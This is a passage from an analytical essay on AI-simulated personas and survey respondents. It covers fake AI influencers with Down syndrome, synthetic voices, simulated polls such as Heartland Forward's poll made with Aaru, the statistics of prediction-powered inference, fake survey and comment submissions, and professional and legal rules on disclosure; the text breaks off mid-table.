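Amina, Liv and Jarren became news because somebody noticed them and objected. Cases like these are good evidence that people make such characters without the group's control, and of how they do it. They can't show how often this happens, because characters don't get reported if nobody recognises them as AI or if their groups are happy with them.

CBS News' *Why people are using AI to fake disabilities like Down syndrome online* identified more than 30 accounts on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok that used AI to impersonate people with Down syndrome. Only a few disclosed this. One account, with over 130,000 followers, promoted content on an adults-only site, and its owner told CBS, "Yeah, I make good money from it." Another claimed to be raising money for the National Down Syndrome Society, which had never asked it to.

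The CBS figure of 30 fake accounts is a minimum. The journalists didn't report how many accounts they checked, so the fakes could be a large or a tiny share of the total. A better estimate would require randomly sampling accounts that use a tag such as #DownSyndrome and checking who runs each one.

Alex Bolden, who has Down syndrome and works for the Society, had spent years building an Instagram following of 24,000. "It's not right to steal our stories just to get attention online," he told CBS. 404 Media's *People are using AI to create influencers with Down syndrome* describes a network that takes videos from creators without Down syndrome and gives them AI-generated faces with features of the condition. Those creators can point to the original video and demand that the copy be removed, but people with Down syndrome have a much harder time objecting to an invented face, because it copies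 none of them in particular.

The platforms removed the accounts that CBS had asked about. Meta also took down many sexualised deepfakes after a complaint from Down Syndrome International, a global network of organisations. But by June 2026 there was a new trend of using AI characters who appeared to have Down syndrome to advertise products, according to The Star's *AI-generated videos use Down syndrome to make sales* (2026). Removing one account does little to stop an anonymous owner from opening another.

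### Voices for sale

A voice can depict a group without a face or life story. ElevenLabs sells synthetic speech and offers ready-made characters, such as "The Parisian temptress" and "The velvet gentleman", that can read any text a user supplies. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, June 2026) tested how people perceive these voices.

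The researchers chose ten popular voices, six advertised with words such as "flirty" and four with words such as "informative". They had the six flirtatious voices read both ElevenLabs' suggestive scripts and a neutral passage, to separate the effect of the voice from that of the words. 120 listeners in the United States and Canada, 61 women and 59 men, heard 30 clips each and picked three adjectives per clip from a list of 36. The table shows what share of the adjectives chosen for the flirtatious voices were sexual, such as "seductive".

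| Text | Female voices | Male voices |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestive script | 57% | 46% |
| Neutral passage | 36% | 18% |

Five of the 36 adjectives were sexual, so a listener picking at random would choose a sexual one about 14% of the time. When the text was neutral, listeners chose sexual adjectives for male voices at close to that rate, but they still heard the female voices as sexual. Across all the clips, listeners also more often described female voices as submissive and male voices as dominant or positive.

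The study included only three flirtatious voices of each gender, and its statistical analysis accounted for differences between listeners but not between voices. The results are therefore strong evidence about these six voices, which were the most popular in their categories, but weaker evidence about the rest of ElevenLabs' catalogue.

One listener heard "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy". Others called the Parisian temptress voice "soooo cringe". Several comments on male voices included words like "threatening" and "predatory". Men attracted only to women were less likely than other listeners to choose negative words for the flirtatious female voices. If ElevenLabs judged these voices by these men's reactions, it would have little reason to change them, even if women disliked them.

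Ross and colleagues contrast the synthetic voices with phone sex work, where a woman performs the part herself. With the synthetic version, they write, "it is unclear that any human woman retains agency, control, or profits". Finding out would require records rather than a listening test. The records would need to show whose speech ElevenLabs used to train its system, what those people agreed to, and whether they receive anything when a customer uses a voice.

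### A character made with the group

Down Syndrome International, which complained to Meta about deepfakes, had earlier helped create Kami, a computer-generated young woman with Down syndrome who has an Instagram account. *Introducing Kami* explains that the organisation worked with an advertising agency, a digital modelling company and more than 100 young women with Down syndrome who volunteered. The organisation had the women's portraits combined into a single face, which designers turned into a 3D model. The women also helped shape Kami's voice and personality. Kami tells viewers "I'm not real" in an introductory video quoted in Kinross' *Meet Kami, 'a virtual girl with an extra chromosome'*.

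The organisation evidently doesn't object to every artificial person with Down syndrome. Its volunteers consented and shared in the authorship, and Kami was openly artificial. It is less clear what control the volunteers had later. Down Syndrome International's *Kami*, the project's public description, states that "a group of people" controls what a virtual influencer says, but doesn't identify the women as that group or mention payment or a right to withdraw. Withdrawal would also be awkward to arrange. If one woman in a hundred took back her portrait, the average face would barely change and Kami would continue, so only a collective decision could end the character.

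Consent raises a similar problem, because a hundred volunteers who agree to the use of their own portraits can't consent on behalf of everyone with Down syndrome. An organisation with members in many countries has a better claim to do that, at least if people with the condition have a real say in running it. No comparable organisation could approve a flirtatious voice on behalf of all women.

Money can't make up for a lack of the other kinds of control. If Mason gave all the subscription money to Aboriginal rangers, Jarren could still tell Aboriginal critics to scroll on. If Mason hired Aboriginal writers but kept the final decision, they would share the authorship and the proceeds but couldn't stop him from using the character after they left.

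The most important kind of control depends on how the character works. Jarren's videos are finished before anyone sees them, so Aboriginal reviewers could approve each one in advance. Nobody can do that for a chatbot like Liv or Amina, because it writes a new answer for every visitor. A refugee organisation might approve Amina after reading a hundred replies, and the next visitor might still get an answer that praises a militia commander. The group therefore needs to be able to read the answers the chatbot has given and to shut it down.

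## Whether simulated voices displace real participants

A group that can correct its persona, or shut it down, may still find that nobody invites its members any more. Simulation could crowd people out in at least four ways:

- *Budgets*: an organisation spends less on recruiting people and more on running models.
- *Claimed consultation*: an organisation says it has heard from a group that it only simulated.
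- *Flooding*: automated answers fill a survey or a public consultation meant for people.
- *Lower regard*: poor simulations make listeners take the group's real views less seriously.

### How many people can a simulation save?

An organisation that uses simulated answers responsibly still needs some human ones, because otherwise it can't measure the model's errors. Statisticians have a method for combining the two, called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a council wants to know how much residents support a new bus lane. It simulates an answer for each of a very large number of residents and also puts the question to a random few of them. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimate as

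$$\hat\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{asked}})$$

Here *ȳ* is the average real answer, and the two *f̄* terms are the average simulated answers for all residents and for those the council asked. If the simulated answers are more favourable to bus lanes among the people asked than among all residents, the estimate moves down. The weight *λ* depends on how well the simulation tracks real people. The best weight for a useless simulation is zero, which means the council uses only the real answers.

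With the best weight and plenty of simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-r^2)}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of people asked, *σ*² is the variance of their answers and *r* is the correlation between a person's real and simulated answers. An ordinary survey has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. So to keep the same precision, the council needs only (1 − *r*²) times as many people as before.

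| Correlation *r* | People needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.2 | 960 |

Because the formula squares the correlation, a mediocre simulation saves very few interviews. At the Columbia twins' average correlation of 0.20, the saving would be about 4%.

Tests of the method on real surveys have found savings of about that size. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, tested it on answers from more than 2,000 people with digital twins and on a large political survey from 2024. When every question got the same number of human answers, adding simulated ones cut the mean squared error by 3.6% in the first dataset and 1.5% in the second, equivalent to saving roughly the same percentage of interviews. The best weight for the simulated answers was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in the first dataset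 and 40 of the 133 in the second. In a separate test, Krsteski and colleagues increased the effective sample size by at most 14%, equivalent to interviewing about 12% fewer people.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan increased the savings from simulation by collecting a larger share of the human answers on the questions it handled worst. If two questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, their rule divides the human answers in proportion to the square root of the variance that the simulation leaves unexplained. For example, if simulated and human answers have a correlation of 0.9 on one question and 0.2 on the other, and human answers vary equally on both, the rule would assign about 308 of 1,000 human answers to the first question and 692 to the second. Using the rule raised the overall savings to 11.4% and 10.5%. It also gives an organisation on a tight budget a reason to keep asking people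 about the subjects on which models are unreliable.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured the savings differently, as the number of randomly chosen people needed to match a model's accuracy. They tested 16 models on 961 older survey questions and 250 questions from October and November 2026. Each model was worth 6 to 23 people on the older questions and 7 to 49 on the new ones. Adding the best model to a poll of 1,000 people would therefore make it about as accurate as a poll of 1,023 people on the older questions, or 1,049 on the new ones. All 16 models together were worth only 25 people on the older questions, because they mostly made the same mistakes.

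If a model adds as much information as 20 or 30 respondents regardless of a study's size, it hardly matters to a national pollster but would nearly double the effective size of a study of 30 people. Researchers are therefore most tempted to use a model in small studies, which are often studies of small groups. But in surveys such as Afrobarometer, which cover populations that are underrepresented online, the best model added only as much information as 13 to 17 respondents.

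Leaving whole questions to the model was also less effective than asking people every question. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people everything and adding the best model was equivalent to a sample of 81 people. Asking 100 people half the questions and having the model fill in the rest, with the real answers in its prompt, was equivalent to 72. An earlier poll was also a better substitute than a simulation. When a weekly poll repeated a question within five weeks, the earlier human result was equivalent to a sample of 286 people, compared with 18 to 86 for the models.

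### Cutting every group by the same share

The formula can go wrong for a minority even when an organisation applies it carefully to the whole population. Suppose a survey interviews 900 members of a majority and 100 members of a minority, and a future model reaches a correlation of 0.9 for the majority but 0.2 for the minority. The organisation sees that the majority needs 19% of its interviews and cuts every group to 19%.

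| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews before | 900 | 100 |
| Interviews needed for the same precision | 171 | 96 |
| Interviews after the cut | 171 | 19 |
| Margin of error before | ±3.3 points | ±9.8 points |
| Margin of error after | ±3.3 points | ±22 points |

The margins apply when a question is evenly split and the organisation corrects each group's simulated answers separately. Each group's precision depends on the correlation within that group, as Chen and colleagues show for comparisons between two groups.

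The national margin of error would rise only from 3.1 to 3.7 points, so an organisation that checked only the national figure would barely notice the change, but the minority's result would be almost useless. Keeping the 77 interviews still needed for the minority would bring the total to 267, still a saving of 73%.

The damage would be smaller with today's models. At a correlation of 0.5 for the majority, the organisation would cut every group's interviews by a quarter, leaving the minority with 75 when it needed 96. So if models improve only for the majority, a uniform cut would do more harm to everyone else.

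The cut also leaves too few people to show that the simulation is inaccurate for the minority. With 19 people, a measured correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.28 to 0.60, so the organisation could easily believe that the simulation works tolerably well for them. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that even 30 human respondents from a subgroup are too few to support a strong claim about accuracy in either direction.

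Some of Bang and colleagues' advice could hurt small groups. Their best model was as informative as interviewing 27 members of a group when it had no real answers to work from, but as informative as interviewing 163 when its prompt included the survey's result for the whole population. They therefore recommend measuring the overall result well instead of deliberately interviewing many extra members of subgroups. But they also recommend full human samples for populations underrepresented online, which include many small groups.

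I would follow the second recommendation when the two conflict. The figure of 163 is an average over twenty standard groups, such as women and party supporters, in one American poll whose questions were mostly about politics around an election, so it is weak evidence about groups like deaf Americans or recent refugees.

### Who is buying simulated answers

Companies say they are adopting simulation quickly. Qualtrics, a survey software company developing synthetic panels, surveyed 3,198 market researchers in 14 countries for its 2025 trends report. According to Research Live's *Researchers predict synthetic responses will dominate in coming years*, 69% said they had used synthetic responses in the past year, and 71% expected them to make up most of market research within three years.

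Those figures don't measure how many human interviews the simulations replaced. The 69% would include both a researcher who once tested a questionnaire on a chatbot and one who has stopped using human panels entirely. Qualtrics also benefits if its customers think everyone else is switching to simulations.

In the next year's survey, covered in Research Live's *Most researchers using AI regularly, finds Qualtrics study*, 37% of teams that used no synthetic responses or specialised AI tools reported flat or falling demand for research, compared with 20% of other teams. If synthetic responses helped cause this difference, they may have increased the total amount of research, including some with real people. But teams with growing budgets are more likely to buy new tools, which could also explain the difference.

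Investors have put money into replacing survey respondents with simulations. Aaru, a start-up that simulates consumers and voters, has reached a valuation of $1 billion, according to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, published in spring 2026. Its clients include the accounting firm EY and McDonald's. Fortune (2026) describes how Aaru wins customers by rerunning their old surveys with simulated people. EY had spent six months surveying 3,600 people in 30 countries, and 82% of those asked said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. About 40% of Aaru's simulated people said the same. Ned Koh, a co-founder of Aaru, put the share who actually stay at 20% to 30%.

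The simulation came much closer than the survey to what heirs actually do, which matters to a bank trying to predict how many clients it will lose. But this is only one question, the seller chose it, and its true answer was already known. Silver Bulletin points out that Aaru and EY made no prediction in advance. The bank would also have lost some information by skipping the survey. If 82% of heirs intend to stay but most leave, many change their minds, and only they can explain why.

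Evidence from political campaigns is thinner. The Express Tribune reported that one campaign in California relied primarily on Aaru for its polling. The same article credits Aaru with predicting the result of a 2024 primary in New York. The California campaign is the clearest reported case of a campaign relying more on simulation than on ordinary polls, though the newspaper didn't report how much the campaign had polled real voters before.

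John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told Silver Bulletin before the 2026 midterms that if campaigns were using simulated voters, "people are keeping it incredibly quiet". Republican campaigns may be more willing to use them. Displacement is hard to study because a campaign that replaced its focus groups with simulated voters has no reason to announce it.

Traditional polls still existed in autumn 2026, when Verasight found polling averages for all fourteen Senate races in its test. Cameron Fink, another co-founder of Aaru, had predicted in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election.

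### A poll without respondents

In March 2026 Heartland Forward, a think tank in Arkansas, began a campaign to halve the number of American women who die from pregnancy or childbirth. To show that the public supported it, Heartland Forward (2026) published a national poll under the heading "A Clear National Mandate". Olivia Walton, who founded the think tank's maternal health centre, said that "Americans in every region of the country support the need to act".

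Aaru had simulated all of the poll's American respondents. A note near the end of the press release mentions a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults", which a hurried reader could take to mean that adults had filled in a survey.

Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), which summarizes the results, explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals and claims that the method, unlike ordinary polling, isn't subject to factors like bias. It gives some figures for particular groups, reporting, for example, that 51.1% of "Black respondents" were extremely concerned about maternal deaths, compared with 28.8% of White ones, and that 67.7% of "rural respondents" said they or someone close to them had had complications in pregnancy or childbirth.

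The last figure is the most troubling. A model can estimate, perhaps correctly, how many rural families have had a difficult birth, but it can't describe one from experience. A state legislator who read that two thirds of rural respondents had described such experiences would reasonably think that someone had already asked rural families, and would have less reason to hold a hearing. A false claim of consultation could therefore displace these families even if no one decided to exclude them.

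News coverage left out some of what little explanation there was. Silver Bulletin noticed that Axios reported that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses" without mentioning that the people were simulated. An editor's note now at the end of Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), published on the day of the launch, explains that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. But twelve days after the launch, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated the think tank's figure that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue, again without mentioning the simulation.

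The campaign still consulted real people, commissioning a survey of 1,001 registered voters in July. Of these, 77% said that maternal health in America needed to improve, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026). The question was different, so this result neither confirms nor refutes Aaru's 88%, but it suggests that the simulation was broadly right about public concern. Axios gives survey results for Republican women and Trump voters, but not for Black or rural respondents. For those groups, the campaign's figures in circulation are still the simulated ones.

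Other pollsters have mixed real and simulated people. The Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 humans, so about 23% of its "respondents" were simulated. Calculating the margin of error from all 487 would give 4.4 points, but the humans alone support a margin of 5.1. Even a co-founder of Electric Twin, which sells simulated audiences, wouldn't defend the practice to Silver Bulletin.

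Some organisations that collect polls try to exclude simulated ones. FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages election polls, explains in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* that it refuses them because a poll is a way of talking to people. This rule works only if pollsters are honest about their methods.

On 20 October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted making up survey data. Its numbers had already entered the polling averages of *The New York Times*, FiftyPlusOne and others. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, also found Wedgewood in chatbots' answers about 15 midterm races. FiftyPlusOne exposed the firm by examining its raw data. Whether or not Wedgewood used AI, the case shows that invented public opinion can spread widely before anyone checks whether the respondents exist. A language model would make such raw data much easier to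 fake.

### Fake members in real surveys

Simulated people also turn up in surveys meant for real ones. Opt-in polls, which anyone can join for a small reward, are most at risk. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* gives a hypothetical example of a fraudster whose five AI accounts each take 200 surveys a day at a dollar per survey, earning $30,000 a month. Pew recruits its own panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and its members answer fewer than two surveys a month for about $11 per survey. A member who used an AI to answer them would earn at most about $22 a month.

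The technology for such fraud exists. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in the journal *PNAS* that an AI agent built to take online surveys had passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the questions that pollsters use to catch careless or automated respondents. His result doesn't show how many such agents have already gotten into surveys.

The best count of fake answers comes from a November 2024 opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults, which Mercer (2026) analysed in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. For example, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920. Overall, 18% failed at least one trap question.

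Most of these respondents were probably people in a hurry. Only 1% of the answers to an open question looked AI-written, although subtler AI text could have gone unnoticed. The survey also predates today's agents, so 1% is a poor guide to the present. The share may have been much higher among paid online workers even before this survey. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* mentions an experiment in which researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model to do a task, so the answers of these real people came partly from a model.

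Fake respondents affect some groups more than others because they disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. They may do this because researchers look hard for such people and claiming to be one gets a respondent into more surveys. In Mercer's data, trap questions flagged respondents who said they were Hispanic at a rate 22 percentage points higher than for White respondents.

A small number of fake respondents can distort a poll's results for a minority. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people includes 100 members of a minority, 70 of whom support a policy. Fifty fake members join, and 15 of them say they support it. The fakes make up less than 5% of the whole sample but a third of the minority respondents, and measured support within the minority falls from 70% to 57%. If the pollster had stopped recruiting once it had 100 members of the minority, the fakes would also have taken places that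 real members could have filled.

People pretending to be young changed the apparent winner among young voters in Mercer's survey. Before any screening, Donald Trump led Kamala Harris by 2 points among voters aged 18 to 29. Harris led by 3 after the trap questions removed suspicious respondents, and by 6 after a commercial screening service did so.

Defences against fake participants also exclude real people. The commercial service would have removed nearly half of the sample. Matching names and addresses to voter records removed 64%, most of them genuine, because many honest people aren't registered to vote or don't want to give a pollster their address. The matching also raised the share of suspicious answers among those who remained. This is the most direct evidence here that real participants are excluded because of fake ones, though AI produced very few of the fakes.

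If agents become impossible to detect, a company may decide that human answers are no more trustworthy than simulated ones and stop paying for them. Flooding surveys with agents would then also shift spending towards simulation.

### Comments to regulators

Public consultations are easier to flood than surveys, since anyone can usually send in a comment without proving who they are. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, had a language model write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments received. When Weiss showed people a mixture of real and generated comments, they did no better than chance at telling them apart. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew the comments.

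New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake. The people behind them needed only ordinary software and stolen or invented names. Newer AI models can now make every fake comment different and well argued, so the simplest check, looking for copies, no longer catches them.

Neither case shows that fewer real people commented. An American agency isn't supposed to count comments like votes, so a real patient's account of losing Medicaid should have carried the same weight next to a thousand fakes. But staff have to find that account first, and if they have a week to read 2,000 comments, they have half as much time for each as they would with 1,000. An agency that demands proof of identity to keep out software-written comments may also lose people who are afraid to give their names.

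### Lower regard

Poor simulations could plausibly make people respect a group's views less, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Some students at the campus assembly found the invented business owners too selfish, but nobody checked whether those students then took real owners less seriously. The closest parallel is research on exercises that simulate disability, such as wearing a blindfold, which can lower participants' opinion of what disabled people can do.

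Fake survey answers could have a similar effect. Bogus respondents tend to say yes to everything and often claim to be young. Pew Research Center warns that opt-in polls give wrong results for young adults and for rare attitudes such as support for political violence, and that some news organisations have had to retract stories. Anyone who read such a story and missed the retraction may still think young people are more extreme than they are.

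An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers would randomly assign council officials to read a crude persona of a disabled resident, an accurate one, or nothing. All the officials would then read the same letter from a real disabled resident and say how much weight it deserved. If those who had read the crude persona gave the letter less weight than the others did, that would be good evidence of harm.

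### Measuring a fall in participation

None of this research measured whether fewer people took part because an organisation had begun to simulate them. The surveys of buyers record adoption, the statistical work calculates how many interviews an organisation could cut, and the cases show what organisations claimed.

Comparing participant numbers before and after organisations adopt simulation would overstate displacement, because participation was already falling. The University of Michigan Alumni Association's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026) gives falling response rates and rising costs as reasons for the interest in simulation. Suppose organisations that adopt simulation go from 1,000 interviews a year to 700, while similar organisations that don't adopt it go from 1,000 to 850. The estimated loss from simulation would be 150 interviews a year, not 300. Even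 that estimate would be too high if the organisations with the worst recruitment problems were the most likely to adopt it.

A randomised trial would avoid this. Researchers could recruit local councils that regularly consult disabled residents, give half of them a persona tool immediately and the others the same tool two years later. They would record how many disabled people each council invited, how many came, and how much it spent on reaching them. If councils hear from an average of 40 disabled residents a year, with a standard deviation of 20, detecting a fall of 10 with the usual 80% chance would take about 63 councils in each half:

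$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 20^2}{10^2} \approx 63$$

Measuring attendance alone would not detect a loss of influence. Independent readers could compare each council's final decision with what the residents had asked for, without knowing which councils had the tool. The trial would also need to last more than one budget cycle, since a council that first uses the tool alongside residents' input can gradually come to use it instead.

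### Gaps that simulation could fill

Simulation does not displace people who would not have been consulted anyway. The Ash Center at Harvard published an essay suggesting that campaigns could use language models to generate more data about populations too small to measure reliably. A campaign with three Samoan voters in its poll might learn of a concern it would otherwise have missed.

But if a group is too small to measure, nobody can check whether the extra data are right, so the persona's suggestion is mainly a reason to call a Samoan community organisation.

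A better argument for simulation is that it could free money to interview groups that are expensive to reach. In the example of 900 majority and 100 minority participants, suppose an interview costs $20 for the majority and $60 for the minority. With a correlation of 0.9, the survey would need 729 fewer majority interviews, saving $14,580. That would pay for interviews with 243 more members of the minority and cut the margin of error for that group from 9.8 to 5.3 points, even without using simulation for them. With a correlation of 0.2, the survey would need only 36 fewer majority interviews, which would pay for 12 more with the minority.

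So this benefit mostly depends on better models and on somebody deciding to spend the savings on real participants. There are commercial reasons to do so. Nate Silver, the founder of Silver Bulletin, argues that cheap statistical inference makes original data more valuable, because a campaign's rivals can buy the same model but don't have its interviews. His example of a voter worth extra effort to reach is a young Black man who voted for Trump.

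AI can also help organisations reach more real people. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some campaigns in the 2026 midterms tried automated text conversations to hear from more voters than before, and sometimes to persuade them. At the campus assembly, where one delegate had worried about a poor substitute for bringing in diverse voices, texting the café owners for their views would at least have given them a chance to reply.

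## Rules for labelling, limiting and sharing control of simulated voices

Many organisations will go on simulating people they could have asked, so professional bodies, researchers and a few polling companies have written rules for simulated voices. Most of these rules are about disclosure. Some also limit what an organisation may decide on the basis of a simulation, but very few give the simulated group any control over the simulation.

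### What a label has to contain

At the campus assembly, a facilitator suggested role framing, which means presenting the personas openly as role-play. A useful rule has to go further and require telling the audience that the voice is simulated, what its makers built it from, what it is for, and which people nobody has consulted.

Suppose a transport authority has an AI persona comment on the design of a bus shelter, and it produces "I can't stand for twenty minutes, and there's nowhere to sit." A full label might read:

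> An AI wrote this comment from a one-sentence description of a disabled passenger. We are using it to find problems to raise with the designers. We have not yet asked any disabled passengers. We will meet some on 12 May.

The date does the most to prevent displacement, because anyone can check whether the meeting took place. Shorter labels make very different claims about the same output:

| Label | What a reader may conclude | What would check it |
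|---|---|---|
| "Role-play" | Somebody might say this | Nothing, as the label makes no claim about real passengers |
| "Missing point: is there enough seating?" | The plan may have overlooked seating | The drawings of the shelter |
| "Representative of disabled passengers" | Disabled passengers in general object to the shelter | A survey of disabled passengers |

The label "missing point" suits a design meeting best because it turns the comment into a question the designers can answer. "Role-play" makes clear that the speaker is simulated, but readers can't tell from it whether the complaint has any basis. The third label needs evidence that a one-sentence persona can't supply.

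Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, about AI personas that followed the 2024 British general election, shows how a partial label can fail. Ipsos cautions that its personas "cannot fully replicate the complexities of human experiences" and recommends them mainly for early creative work. But it lists among its "key findings" that local candidates' statements had a large effect, with four out of five personas moving to a candidate from a party they hadn't preferred before. A campaign manager skimming the page could easily mistake this for a finding about real voters.

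A label also has to stay with a finding when others quote it. The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026) recounts that Heartland Forward's label was missing from the first Axios story, whose readers could discover the simulation only by clicking through the links. The safest place for the label is inside the claim, because a journalist in a hurry is much less likely to drop the word "simulated" from "88% of simulated adults" than from a note eight paragraphs below.

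### Do labels change what people believe?

The closest experiment tested labels on arguments rather than on simulated opinions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Most people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the messages changed participants' opinions.

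This doesn't necessarily mean that labelling has failed, since the case for a bench in a bus shelter is equally good whoever wrote it. Labelling would fail if readers also became surer that most disabled passengers want the bench. A direct test would show people the same comment under each of the three labels, then ask them what share of disabled passengers would agree with it and whether the authority still needs to meet any of those passengers. If half the readers normally thought a meeting was necessary, detecting a fall to 40% would take about 385 people per label.

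Labels may still affect how people regard the speaker. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which emotional messages seemed less authentic to people who knew that an AI had written them. So a label could lower a persona's standing without reducing the influence of its arguments.

Disclosing the AI personas in a focus group that also includes people could also change what the people say. Novelli and colleagues suggest that participants may hold back if they doubt that an AI understands them, or voice more extreme views because they feel freer from social norms. They still presume that secrecy is unacceptable in research on political views. Any delay in telling participants would need a strong justification, independent review, an immediate debriefing and a real chance to stop further use of the data.

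### What the professional codes require

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, tightened its rules in June 2026. Under its *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings count as participants or respondents, and researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. In the draft it sent to members in March, AAPOR (2026) argued that naming the source of responses helps readers judge whether the data are authentic.

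Heartland Forward's "Maternal Health Poll" would break the rule on wording twice, with "Poll" and with "Black respondents", though it came out before the amendment. The Public Sentiment Institute would have to say how many of its "respondents" were human.

The international code for market research, ICC/ESOMAR (2025), has a wider reach but is less strict about wording. More than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognise it, and Marketing Mind's *MRSI Adopts ICC/ESOMAR 2025 Code, Tightens Ethics For An AI-driven Insights Industry* (2025) reports that the Market Research Society of India has adopted the new edition.

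| | AAPOR | ICC/ESOMAR |
|---|---|---|
| Can simulated answers be called a survey? | No | No specific rule |
| What must the public learn? | How the AI produced the responses, and how many responses came from humans | Whether AI or synthetic data played a "significant role", and how far humans supervised it |
| Must researchers test accuracy for each group? | No | No, but they must disclose gaps in how well the data represent the population |
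| Must the depicted group consent? | No | No |

AAPOR's code has some loopholes. Researchers must report how humans checked the AI's output, but they may instead state that this information is unknown. They must give the number of people behind each subgroup figure only if someone requests it, and they have 30 days to respond. By then, a misleading headline about a minority has usually already influenced readers. Under another clause, researchers should make clear that "not all participants were human", although the code defines participants as human.

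ICC/ESOMAR gives data subjects, the people whose data a researcher uses, the right to refuse to take part, and to withdraw later and have their data deleted where feasible. A blind woman who gave an interview for a digital twin would have these rights, but one who gave nothing would not, even if a persona imitates her group. When an AI persona interviews people, ICC/ESOMAR requires researchers to tell participants about the persona at the start.

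The Market Research Society in Britain also published *Guidance on Using AI and Related Technologies* in November 2023. A later paper by its data analytics group, *AI and Synthetic Data in Market Research* (2025), warns that synthetic data miss sudden shifts, such as the change in travel habits after the pandemic.

Codes like these depend on professional discipline for enforcement. AAPOR can investigate a complaint, and ESOMAR's members must cooperate with its disciplinary inquiries. The threat of discipline is a reasonable deterrent for an established pollster with a reputation to lose, but probably a weak one for a technology start-up whose customers have never heard of either body.

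### How far the law reaches

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty of role framing. Providers of AI systems that talk to people must design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This would cover a chatbot like the refugee character Amina. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must also disclose it, but the Act defines a deepfake as realistic content that resembles existing persons, places or events. Jarren, the AI-generated wildlife presenter, does not copy a particular man, so it is debatable whether he counts as a deepfake.

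The Act also requires disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A press release that a person wrote about simulated percentages seems to fall outside this duty, because AI produced only the numbers. Article 50 also does not require anyone to identify the people who were not consulted.

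Copies of real individuals face tougher rules. A persona of a named living person can raise problems under both the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which is why *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* deals only with hypothetical respondents. The tougher rules have the awkward side effect of giving developers a reason to prefer invented characters, which are copies of no real person who could complain.

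Duties to consult the public protect better against displacement. In English law, a public body that consults must do so while its plans can still change, give people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously consider what they say. American agencies making rules under the Administrative Procedure Act must usually give "interested persons an opportunity to participate". The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to consult disabled people closely through the organisations that represent them.

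All three duties predate synthetic personas, so how they apply is open to interpretation, but a simulation seems unlikely to satisfy them. Simulating disabled passengers does not give real ones information, time or opportunity. A council that settled its plan based on a simulation and then held a real consultation only as a formality would probably also fail the English test, because its plan could no longer change. However, most companies owe the public no such duty when they design a product, nor do political parties when they choose a slogan.

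### Who refuses to simulate, and who allows it

Pew has the simplest rule, which is to interview only real people. It runs simulations to learn about the method but doesn't report their results as public opinion. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, Courtney Kennedy, who leads Pew's work on methods, accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately. She would still object to replacing respondents with simulations, because the point of polling is to ask real people about their views.

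Verian, a public policy research company, rules out replacing people with simulated samples in policy research and wants real surveys for any decision with a major impact or a large budget. Like Pew, it has a professional interest in human surveys. It allows simulation for testing whether survey questions are clear, and for getting early reactions to designs or slogans in campaigns aimed at the general population rather than a niche audience.

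Verian's list of permitted uses also includes "cautiously boosting small subgroups" in real data. This is hard to reconcile with its own warning that synthetic samples make inequity worse for seldom-heard groups without reliable data. If a survey has reached eight Somali tenants, adding eighty simulated ones increases the sample size but not the number of real tenants surveyed. Of the uses Verian permits, this is the most likely to hide how few members of a group took part.

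### The rules in "Fake Plastic Voters"

In the paper, the rules that Novelli outlined to Karpas form a grid that grades decisions by risk and personas by how firmly they are anchored in real data and real people. The grid gives the minimum required for each case.

| What the party wants | For internal learning | For a limited, reversible choice | For a high-stakes decision |
|---|---|---|---|
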